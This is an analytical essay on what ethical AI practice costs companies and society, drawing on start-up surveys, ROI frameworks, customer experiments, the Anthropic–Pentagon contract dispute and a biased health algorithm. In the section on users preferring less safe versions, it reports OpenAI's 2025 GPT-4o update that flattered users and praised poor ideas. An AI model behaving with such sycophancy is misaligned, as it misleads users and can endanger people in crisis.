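A start-up that refuses a customer may give up money it needs to survive. For *Ethical AI development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) asked AI start-ups whether they had ever refused a customer on principle. They sent the survey to founders and other executives at 3,790 companies worldwide, most of them drawn from the business database Crunchbase, and received 225 responses (6%) between January and March 2021. The companies were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, and almost 80% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

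The detailed results cover 160 of these companies, of which 93 (58%) had a set of ethical principles for AI. The survey asked whether they had ever taken any of three steps because of those principles:

| Step taken because of the principles | Companies | Share of the 93 with principles | Share of all 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 40% | 23% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 35% | 21% |
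| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 11% | 6% |

More than half of the companies with principles had taken at least one of these steps. The rest may never have faced a conflict, or may have faced one and ignored their principles. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) describes a larger sample from the same project, with 376 responses from 4,593 companies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising that research, says 40% had never invoked their policy in a way that disadvantaged them, which fits the earlier result.

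An earlier web summary by Bessen, Impink and colleagues, *Ethics and AI Startups*, gives very different numbers: among start-ups with principles, 9% had turned down business and 30% had dismissed an employee. The researchers almost certainly swapped the two labels, which makes turning down business look rarer than it was. If 30% of the 93 companies had dismissed someone, that would be about 28 companies, but the full paper counts only ten. The percentages match a bar chart in the paper that compares larger and smaller start-ups, so they probably describe only the larger ones. The paper's text, main table and chart of regions all show more refusals than dismissals. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), the published version, lists dropping data and turning down business as examples of costly steps in its abstract, but doesn't mention dismissals there.

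Even the corrected figure probably overstates how common refusals are among AI start-ups, because executives who care about ethics were presumably more likely to answer. The researchers adjusted their main analysis for differences in age and location between companies that answered and companies that didn't, but they couldn't adjust for interest in ethics. They also point out that some of these decisions might have happened anyway. For example, a founder who turned down a client for being unpleasant and slow to pay might later remember the decision as an ethical one.

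### Do data partners and privacy law make refusals more likely?

Start-ups that worked with another technology company to get data were 23 percentage points more likely than others to have turned down business on principle, 15 points more likely to have dropped training data and 10 points more likely to have dismissed someone. Bessen and colleagues also found that start-ups that had already done work to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, were 18 points more likely to have dropped training data. They were 8 points more likely to have turned down business, but that difference could be due to chance.

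One explanation is that large technology companies and regulators teach start-ups to take ethics seriously, and the start-ups then accept the costs. Bessen and colleagues consider this possible but don't claim to have shown it. They surveyed each company only once, so they can't tell whether the principles or the partnership came first. A large company might ask for principles before it shares data, or it might choose partners that already have them. The start-up's industry could also explain both the principles and the partnership. For example, a company that sells to hospitals may need a partner's data and have customers who expect strict rules.

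The survey's question about partners covered "other technology firms" of any size, which makes the results harder to interpret. In Impink's larger sample, 48% of start-ups had a data-sharing relationship with a technology firm, but only 15% had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Much of the pattern may therefore have little to do with the largest companies.

The GDPR result has a different problem because its two measures can overlap. The researchers counted a start-up as having GDPR experience if it had created a compliance job, moved resources to compliance, or deleted data to comply. They then tested whether such start-ups were more likely to have stopped using data because of their principles. A start-up that deleted one set of customer records could have reported that deletion under both measures.

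### What a refused sale is worth

Companies in the start-up survey reported whether they had ever turned down business. A company that refused one small project counts the same as one that gave up half its sales, so the results can't be used to estimate lost revenue.

The price of a refused contract can also be a poor measure of the loss. Suppose a consultancy refuses a €100,000 project that would have cost €70,000 to deliver. If its staff would otherwise be idle but still have to be paid, the refusal could cost it most of the €100,000. If they work on another project with the same price and costs instead, it loses nothing. A company selling finished software spends little to serve an extra customer and rarely has to turn one customer away to accept another, so nearly the whole price of a refused sale is lost profit.

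KUNGFU.AI, an AI company, turned down its first potential client in January 2018, the month it launched, even though it had no other work. Co-founder Stephen Straus writes in *Turning Away Our First Client* that the project conflicted with the company's values, and that the company has continued to refuse work from time to time. Refusing customers evidently didn't put it out of business, but a company that closed after refusing its only client would be much less likely to publish an article about it.

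Start-ups that refuse business may find it easier to raise money. Impink reports that companies that took costly steps, such as turning down business or dropping data, tended to raise more from investors afterwards, while simply having a policy made no difference. Investors may see a costly step as a sign of a well-run company. Or companies with better prospects may be the ones that can afford to refuse business, and they would have raised more anyway. The 2021 data give some support to this second explanation, since start-ups that had raised money before the end of 2019 were about 12 percentage points more likely to have refused business, but that result is only weakly significant.

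### Features customers don't ask for

Executives also avoid costs by not building features that no customer has ordered. The manager who wouldn't build ethical features without customer demand was one of ten people interviewed for *Implementing AI Ethics*, each from a different Finnish software company. The paper concludes that ethical requirements had no financial value for these executives, though they treated some as technical or legal requirements.

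Several other executives described demand similarly. One said that companies care about environmental values for only two reasons, customer demand and "a little bit of legislation". The same executive said that finance and the product road map drove decisions, then noticed that ethics hadn't come up and added that maybe it should have. Privacy got more attention. One executive dealt with the GDPR almost daily because many of the company's customers were large businesses, and another said that a big company that ignored such rules couldn't exist in a democratic society.

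But a customer who won't pay extra for bias testing may not object to it. The company would then make less profit on each sale without losing customers, unless the testing raised the price or made the product worse. None of the ten executives described losing a customer because of an ethical feature.

Weak demand can also reflect who the customer is. If a city buys software to detect welfare fraud, the city decides which features to pay for, while the applicants who might be wrongly investigated have no say. An executive could be right that no customer has asked for bias testing even if most of the people affected would want it. Privacy law partly avoids this problem because competitors have to meet the same rules.

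### Facial recognition and the police

Large companies have also refused customers. Bessen and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which said in June 2020 that it wouldn't sell facial recognition to police, following similar moves by Amazon and IBM. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use and later extended it, and Microsoft said it would wait for a national law.

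The three companies probably lost less revenue because they acted within days of each other. A company that refuses alone can lose a police department's business to its closest rival. Here the closest rivals had refused too, although smaller suppliers could still make the sale. All three companies also had many other products, whereas a start-up that made only facial recognition software for police would have had to find a new business.

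This makes the episode weak evidence about what ethical limits usually cost. Without figures for each company's expected sales, we can't tell whether they gave up a valuable market or one they were happy to leave.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The figures are clearer in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The terms prohibited using Anthropic's model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

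Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company said it supported all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

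President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would no longer depend on a single provider. Even if Anthropic wins in court, it may not get all of that work back.

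The courts have disagreed so far. In August a federal judge in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different legal basis for the designation. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

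Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the government. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

The direct loss of revenue is small for a company of Anthropic's size. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Its total revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up about 14-fold from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Even if the whole $200 million had been due in those six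 months, it would have been about 1.2% of revenue.

The loss could be larger if the dispute puts off other customers. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the conflict could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. It said customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies preparing to sell shares have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so these warnings don't show that any customer has left.

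Customers could have left quickly, because about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments. The rapid growth therefore makes a mass departure very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a substantial loss. If revenue would have grown 15-fold without the dispute instead of 14-fold, the dispute cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion in sales, and that loss wouldn't appear in its accounts. The revenue total also includes sales from January and February, before the refusal, and sales to any customers who chose Anthropic because of its stand.

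Anthropic kept its right to set the two limits. It was able to defend them partly because the government was such a small customer. SpaceX, by comparison, told investors that good relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business, as Deccan Chronicle notes. A company in that position would risk far more by refusing the same demand. The case is also unusual because most customers who dislike a supplier's rules can only take their own money elsewhere, not order other parts of the government to stop buying.

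### When users prefer the less safe version

Safety can conflict with a product's popularity even when no customer asks for anything harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. The model praised poor ideas and agreed with people when it should have questioned them, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

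OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, people who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

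This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI choosing flattery over safety. Suppose a company compares two versions of a chatbot and users prefer the more flattering one 55% of the time. If the team releases whichever version users prefer at every update, the chatbot could become steadily more flattering. To hold back the preferred version, the team would have to justify a worse score to its managers with only the testers' unease as evidence.

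But a high rating may not bring in revenue. People rate what they like at that moment, and may later stop trusting a chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant. The value of popularity also depends on how the company makes money. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee brings in the same revenue whether they send ten messages or 100, and the extra messages cost money to answer. Longer and more frequent use is worth much more to a company that sells advertising or is competing to make its chatbot the one people open every day.

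OpenAI didn't say in its explanation how many users or how much revenue it lost by withdrawing the flattering version. A company could measure such losses by leaving a random group of users on the flattering version for several months and comparing the share who kept paying with the share among other users. This would give a much better answer than ratings do, but the company would knowingly be giving some people a version it had withdrawn as unsafe.

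## Does the company earn the cost back?

Some ethical work clearly pays for itself, but nobody has shown how often. A company could earn the cost back by avoiding an expensive failure, charging more, selling to buyers who insist on ethical safeguards, keeping its staff, or making a better product. The best evidence is on whether customers will pay more. Many say they would, but usually only a small amount.

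### Three kinds of return

Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues (2023), in *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, describe direct, reputational and capability returns. Direct returns are money earned or saved, such as sales to new customers or fines avoided. Reputational returns are improvements in what customers, staff, investors and governments think of the company, which may bring in money later. Capability returns are skills and tools that the company can reuse. The return on investment (ROI) is then

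ROI = (present value of all returns − cost) / cost

In their invented example, a company with $100 million in revenue pays $1 million for a platform that manages AI risks. A year later, the platform saves it from a fine of 6% of revenue, the maximum in the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act. The researchers value next year's money at 10% less, so avoiding the $6 million fine is worth $5.4 million today. They add $0.5 million for good press and another $0.5 million for savings on software testing, which require the company to spend a further $0.3 million.

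| Returns counted | Cost | Present value of returns | Net gain | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided fine | $1.0m | $5.40m | $4.40m | 440% |
| Fine and good press | $1.0m | $5.85m | $4.85m | 485% |
| Fine, good press and cheaper testing | $1.3m | $6.30m | $5.00m | 385% |

The last step makes the company $150,000 better off but lowers the ROI, so a manager who looked only at ROI would wrongly reject the step.

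A bigger problem is that the example treats the maximum fine as certain without the platform and impossible with it. Counting only the fine, the platform would have to lower the chance of that fine by about 19 percentage points to break even, which is a lot to expect of software. Bevilacqua and colleagues call the example oversimplified and say that the framework "is not backed by data". The framework is a useful list of things to measure, but it isn't evidence that ethics pays. Three of the five authors worked at IBM, which makes AI governance tools. IBM's *Holistic Return on AI Ethics Framework Calculator* lets companies estimate their own returns, but those estimates can't be more reliable than the companies' guesses about what would have gone wrong.

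### Avoiding expensive failures

Suppose a company can pay $200,000 to audit a product whose failure would cost $5 million. If the audit cuts the chance of failure from 6% to 1%, it saves the company $250,000 on average, which is $50,000 more than the audit costs. If it cuts the chance only to 3%, the average saving is $150,000, and the company loses $50,000 on the audit.

Few companies could tell which of these audits they had bought. Even with no audit, 94 out of 100 such products wouldn't fail, so a year without a failure is weak evidence that an audit worked. A company would need to follow about 770 products with each kind of audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 3% failure rate. A small company might still sensibly buy the weaker audit if a $5 million loss would bankrupt it. People insure their houses for the same reason, though on average they pay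 more in premiums than they get back.

Actual losses vary widely. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit alleging that its hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims that it had collected Illinois users' face data without proper consent. In 2024 its parent company, Meta, agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims. Meta's two settlements together equal a little under 2% of its 2021 revenue.

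Bevilacqua and colleagues cite Facebook's 2021 shutdown of the same face recognition system as an example of avoided costs. But the shutdown came after the Illinois settlement and didn't protect the company from the Texas claim over past use. Asking users for clear permission at the start would probably have cost far less.

Famous cases show how large a loss can be, but not how likely it is. EY (2025), a consultancy that advises companies on responsible AI, reports that nearly all the organisations it surveyed had lost money through problems such as compliance failures, sustainability setbacks and biased outputs. It puts the UK share at nearly 98% and the average UK loss at an estimated $3.9 million. Losses across the whole survey totalled $4.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025).

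These losses are survey estimates and have not been audited. If nearly every company lost money, most of those with careful oversight must have lost some too, so a company can't work out from the totals how much of its loss better oversight would have prevented.

### Will customers pay for it?

Practitioners often expect ethical design to increase customers' trust. Trust earns money if customers then pay more, buy more or stay longer. Researchers have used choice experiments to test whether customers pay more.

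In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants. Each user chose six times between two hypothetical plans, with the option of picking neither. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated the dollar value of each feature by comparing its effect on the choices with the effect of price. Avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored content $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training $2.97.

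A company shouldn't expect to collect $11.20 from each user, because the choices were hypothetical and the estimates leave out the times when people picked neither plan. Only 18% of these users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, though more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. The gap may be partly because about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. The privacy promise that users value most could also make a product harder to keep safe, because companies use human reviewers to investigate misuse.

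*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an online shopping game, played with real money, in which 610 people could let an AI system personalise their purchases. Personalisation earned them more, but their data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would cost them 30 coins. They then bid for a label guaranteeing no leak in the next round. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price, so nobody gained by bidding less than the label was worth to them.

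People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins (about 35 cents) on average, and the others bid 13.6 (about 27 cents). The label could save them at most 15 coins in the game, so the first group overpaid. Most of what people paid for was probably protection against losing money rather than privacy, because a comparison group bid about as much to avoid a random surcharge that had nothing to do with data.

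The same experiment gives better evidence that privacy affects whether people use a product. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI, the same as when they faced a random surcharge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, only 34% used it if their age, gender and income could leak, compared with 56% if the risk was a surcharge. A company that can give customers a credible figure for the risk might therefore gain users without charging anyone for privacy.

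The results for explainability are mixed. In an investment game in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people paid 76.5% more for AI advice that came with explanations, but the amounts were small, rising from an average of 1.005 game coins to 1.774. In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022), more than 1,000 Germans chose between personal AI assistants. They valued explanations, but minor costs outweighed that value, and they hardly cared about energy efficiency.

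Businesses may pay more for a chatbot that explains itself. In *How to design a value-based Chatbot for the manufacturing industry*, Berger and von Garrel (2023) asked 162 decision-makers at German manufacturers to choose between imaginary chatbots for their employees. They conclude that these buyers would pay €100 per 1,000 requests for a self-explaining chatbot, but they had set that amount in advance. Each offer's price included €100 if the chatbot explained itself and €25 if it didn't, so the premium was really €75. The experiment couldn't show whether buyers would have accepted €150. Eighty of the 162 also "bought" a chatbot in all ten rounds, which suggests that the offers were cheap or that people spend imaginary money easily.

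Fairness seems to be the hardest to sell. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing some of a €10,000 inheritance. Telling some of them that an agency had certified their automated adviser as unbiased had almost no effect on their trust or on how much they would invest. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) found, in one loan-application experiment with 328 people, that the model's fairness didn't reliably change how long people kept using it. This may be because a borrower sees only her own result and can't tell from one refusal whether the model refuses her group more often.

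Customers may also underpay when the benefit is entirely their own. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, let people choose between algorithms, some better for the user than others. In the February 2026 draft, people would pay only 15 cents more for a better algorithm for each extra dollar it was likely to earn them.

### Regulated buyers and better products

Some buyers can't legally choose a cheaper, less careful product. A hospital has to protect its patients' data, so a supplier that can't show how it protects that data may lose the contract, however good its model is. Suppose the privacy work costs €60,000 and the contract would bring in €300,000 in profit before that expense. The work pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning the contract by more than 20 percentage points. This advantage shrinks as competitors meet the same rules, but a supplier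 that stops complying still loses the business.

There is little evidence on how much revenue companies gain from ethical practice. Ethical limits can even shut a company out of a market, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon.

Ethical work can make the product better as well. Bevilacqua and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that corrects biased training data and wins customers it couldn't reach before. Facebook's Portal repair was a real improvement of this kind, but the company didn't report whether it sold more cameras as a result. Even if it did, the extra sales should be compared with what other improvements could have earned for the same money.

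### Do staff stay?

Bevilacqua and colleagues cite an IBM report in which nearly 70% of employees said they were more likely to accept a job at an organisation they considered environmentally and socially responsible. Stating such an intention is easier than acting on it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen resigned over it. Google decided not to renew the contract, which may have prevented more resignations.

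A few departures can still hurt a company. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a direct competitor.

Cases like these don't show how many employees stay because of an ethics programme. To find out, researchers would have to compare resignation rates at similar companies before and after some of them started one. They would need to include resignations among the ethics staff, since an underfunded programme can burn out the people who run it.

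### Surveys that link responsible AI to profit

Consultancies report much larger benefits. EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries. Companies with oversight committees and real-time monitoring of their AI were 34% more likely than others to report revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings, according to GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business*.

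Successful companies may have more oversight because they can afford it. Suppose there are 100 rich companies, of which 80% are growing, and 100 poor ones, of which 40% are growing. Sixty of the rich companies and 20 of the poor ones have an oversight committee, and the committees have no effect on growth. Then 56 of the 80 companies with a committee are growing (70%), compared with 64 of the 120 without one (53%). Companies with a committee are 31% more likely to be growing, which is close to EY's figure.

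Good management could produce the same pattern by improving both oversight and sales. Optimistic executives could also produce it by overstating both their controls and their results.

EY also sells advice on AI governance, which gives it a reason to ask questions that favour oversight and to publicise the answers that do, though its numbers may still be accurate. IBM is in a similar position. *The AI ethics trust engine*, an IBM report by Berente, Bevilacqua and colleagues, argues that there is a "strong business case for AI ethics". Several of the same people wrote a 2024 follow-up to the framework, *On the ROI of AI Ethics and Governance Investments*, which moves the argument from avoiding losses to creating value.

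Ackerman (2025) is more cautious in *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations*. He surveyed 44 professionals working with large North American organisations about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with considerable independence. About 57% saw a strong connection between responsible AI and financial performance, and 41% said agentic AI had already improved their organisation's return on investment, but neither question measured what responsible AI had earned. Ackerman suspects that some respondents were thinking of generative AI in general when they answered the first question. He doubts the answers to the second because companies had only just begun using agentic AI and only 13% of respondents disagreed that the return was hard to calculate.

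A convincing study would have to ensure that a company's success doesn't determine how much it spends on ethics. A large company that plans to audit hundreds of products could choose at random which to audit first. Researchers with no stake in the result could then compare sales, customer departures, resignations, repair costs and legal bills between the two groups, using the company's accounts instead of executives' impressions. They would have to include the cost of the audits and any products the company cancelled.

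Rare failures would still be hard to study. Reliably detecting even a fall in the failure rate from 6% to 1% would take about 210 products in each group, so several companies might have to pool their records. They would also have to follow the products for years, even after withdrawal, since Texas and Meta settled almost three years after Facebook switched off its face recognition system.

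## What does society gain, and who should pay for it?

Ethical practice can bring large benefits to people outside the company, such as medical help they would otherwise have missed. But most published gains are predictions from past data, and researchers have rarely checked what happened to people after a change. The company usually pays for the work even when others get most of the benefit, so it may do too little unless its competitors also have to do this work.

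### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

Many US health systems offer extra support, such as help from dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. There aren't enough places for everyone, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need it most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one that affected millions of patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health-care costs, on the assumption that the sickest people would cost the most.

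That assumption fails when some people get less care than they need. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, misses appointments and costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient as needier. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that the US spends less on Black patients than on White patients because access to care is unequal. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. A team that tested only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have missed this.

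The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and 17.7% of them were Black. The researchers calculated what that share would be if equally sick patients were treated equally. They repeatedly swapped a healthier White patient above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient below it, which raised the share to 46.5%.

People sometimes quote that figure as the effect of changing what the algorithm predicts, but the researchers tested that separately and found a smaller effect. They trained new models on the same hospital's records, each with a different target:

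| | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 17.7% |
| Original algorithm, after the simulated swaps | 46.5% |
| New model predicting total cost | 14.1% |
| New model predicting number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

With 1,000 places, switching the target from cost to chronic conditions would move 126 of them from other people to Black patients. Society gains only if the programme helps the sicker patients more than the people they replace, which seems likely, but the study didn't test it. The change was presumably cheap, since the hospital already had records of patients' illnesses.

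The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new score that combined predictions of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used past records, so it doesn't show how many people later got help or became healthier.

### Gains observed after a change

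An audit by outsiders can lead companies to fix their products. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photo, and found that it did worst on darker-skinned women. They published the results as *Gender Shades* (2018). Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit hadn't covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

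| Company | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the first audit also made fewer errors overall, so they didn't improve results for one group by making the software worse for others. Amazon and Kairos, which weren't in the first audit, still had high error rates. This suggests that the audit helped and that the technology wasn't simply improving everywhere, but nobody can be sure without 2017 figures for those two companies. The test also counted only errors on photos and didn't measure whether people were harmed. More accurate face analysis could harm some people if it makes surveillance easier.

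One of the clearest effects on people's lives comes from correcting a medical formula much simpler than AI. US laboratories used to estimate kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients a healthier result than others for the same blood test, which could delay their joining the transplant waiting list. In January 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct Black patients' waiting times. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years on the list, and that over 2,800 of them had since received a kidney, though some would have received one anyway. The correction made the list fairer, but it didn't create any more kidneys, so other patients had to wait longer.

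Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January and moved staff to security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We can't tell from this count how many of the issues were serious or whether fixing them prevented an attack. An attack would also have hurt Anthropic, so the company itself gets some of the benefit.

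Few results come from systems in actual use. The hospital study, Rodolfa and colleagues' study of four public programmes, and Smith and colleagues' work on property tax models all relied on past data. Amsterdam did try its reweighted model on real applications, and new biases appeared. Predicted gains may therefore be too high, and there isn't enough evidence to estimate what ethical practice is worth to society as a whole.

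### Why a company can rationally do too little

Even a company that knew the full value of the work might stop too early, because much of the benefit is an externality. Suppose a company sells software that ranks patients, and can run up to three rounds of bias testing:

| Round of testing | Cost | Gain to the company | Gain to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
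| Second | $50,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Third | $50,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

The company makes money on the first round and would lose $20,000 on the second, so it stops after one. But the second round would produce $120,000 of benefits for $50,000. The third isn't worth doing even for society, since it costs more than everyone gains from it. In general, a company skips work that society would want if

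b < c < b + e

where b is the company's own gain, c is the cost and e is the gain to everyone else.

Someone else could make up the difference. A hospital could make the second round profitable by contributing $25,000. But the hospital would have to know about the problem, and the patients who would benefit most have no part in the negotiation.

Courts can also make a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that following AI regulations shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees, adding that liability isn't enough by itself. Amodei agrees with that and wants regulation too. A patient who was never offered extra help may not know that an algorithm ranked her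 too low, so she is unlikely to sue.

Several people interviewed by Morley and colleagues suggested making AI companies buy insurance against ethical harms. An insurer could charge less for a well-tested product, which would reward careful companies every year instead of only after a disaster. One interviewee thought companies might eventually need such insurance to operate. However, insurers would need a reliable way to judge products, and only 6% of survey respondents had used an outside ethics audit.

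None of these methods determines who pays in the end. If every supplier has to run the second round of testing, suppliers may raise their prices, and hospitals may pass the increase on to patients or taxpayers. That could still be fair, because the people who benefit would share the cost. It is less fair for a company to keep the savings from poor testing while patients bear the harm.

### Can one company bear the cost alone?

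Morley and colleagues argue that in a competitive market no company can afford the extra cost of ethical practice by itself. This can leave everyone worse off, including the companies. Suppose two companies sell similar software, and each decides whether to do thorough testing. The table shows the first company's profit, and the second company faces the same choice:

| | Competitor tests | Competitor doesn't test |
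|---|---|---|
| Company tests | $10 million | $6 million |
| Company doesn't test | $13 million | $8 million |

Each company earns more by not testing, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip testing and earn $8 million each. If both tested, they would earn $10 million each, perhaps because fewer scandals would make buyers less wary of this kind of software. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule requiring both to test would help the companies as well as the public.

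Not every externality works this way. If both companies earned only $7 million when both tested, they would prefer that nobody test, and would probably lobby against the rule even if it helped patients. So when companies ask for regulation, they may believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or they may expect the rules to hurt their competitors more.

Morley and colleagues argue that competition is a problem, but they didn't measure what a company loses by acting alone, and "no company can afford it" is too strong, since some start-ups turn down business on principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that competition can also spread good practices. He asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in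 the practice. He gives no figures, and the method presumably works best for practices that job candidates can see and competitors can copy cheaply.

A law would make ethical spending easier to justify to shareholders, but Morley and colleagues don't think it can replace ethical judgement. The law sets out what practitioners could do, but they still have to decide what they should do. New laws also take a long time. Morley and colleagues expect lawmakers to act only after practitioners have repeatedly faced the same unclear situation and society has suffered from their bad decisions. Even then, a law can miss the problem. For example, a law requiring accurate predictions would not have fixed the hospital algorithm, because the mistake was in choosing what to predict.

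Many practitioners don't find judgement alone enough, though. Several interviewees wanted enforceable standards, as long as it was clear what the standards required them to do. A company can use both judgement and standards, with the law setting a minimum and staff looking for problems that lawmakers haven't thought of.

### What have common rules cost?

The main argument against common rules is that their fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a rule requires €200,000 of legal and technical work, that is 10% of annual revenue for a company with €2 million in sales and 0.02% for one with €1 billion. Such a rule could drive small companies out of business, even if it was meant to stop careful companies from losing business.

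The GDPR provides some evidence because researchers can compare companies before and after it took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that it caused about a third of the apps on Google's app store to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by about half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that a week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated by a standard measure. That fits the argument that privacy rules favour large companies, though these are short-term results.

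The GDPR was partly meant to make companies keep less personal data, so larger effects on data use can be a sign that it worked. Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that two years after the law took effect, European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and did 15% less computing. They estimate that the law made data about 20% more expensive for European companies. None of these three results measures the value of the privacy that people gained, so they can't show whether the law was worth its cost.

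There are only forecasts of what the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act will cost. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and include managing risks, keeping records and allowing human oversight. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance might add €3,000–7,500. The total is about 5–9% of the system's value.

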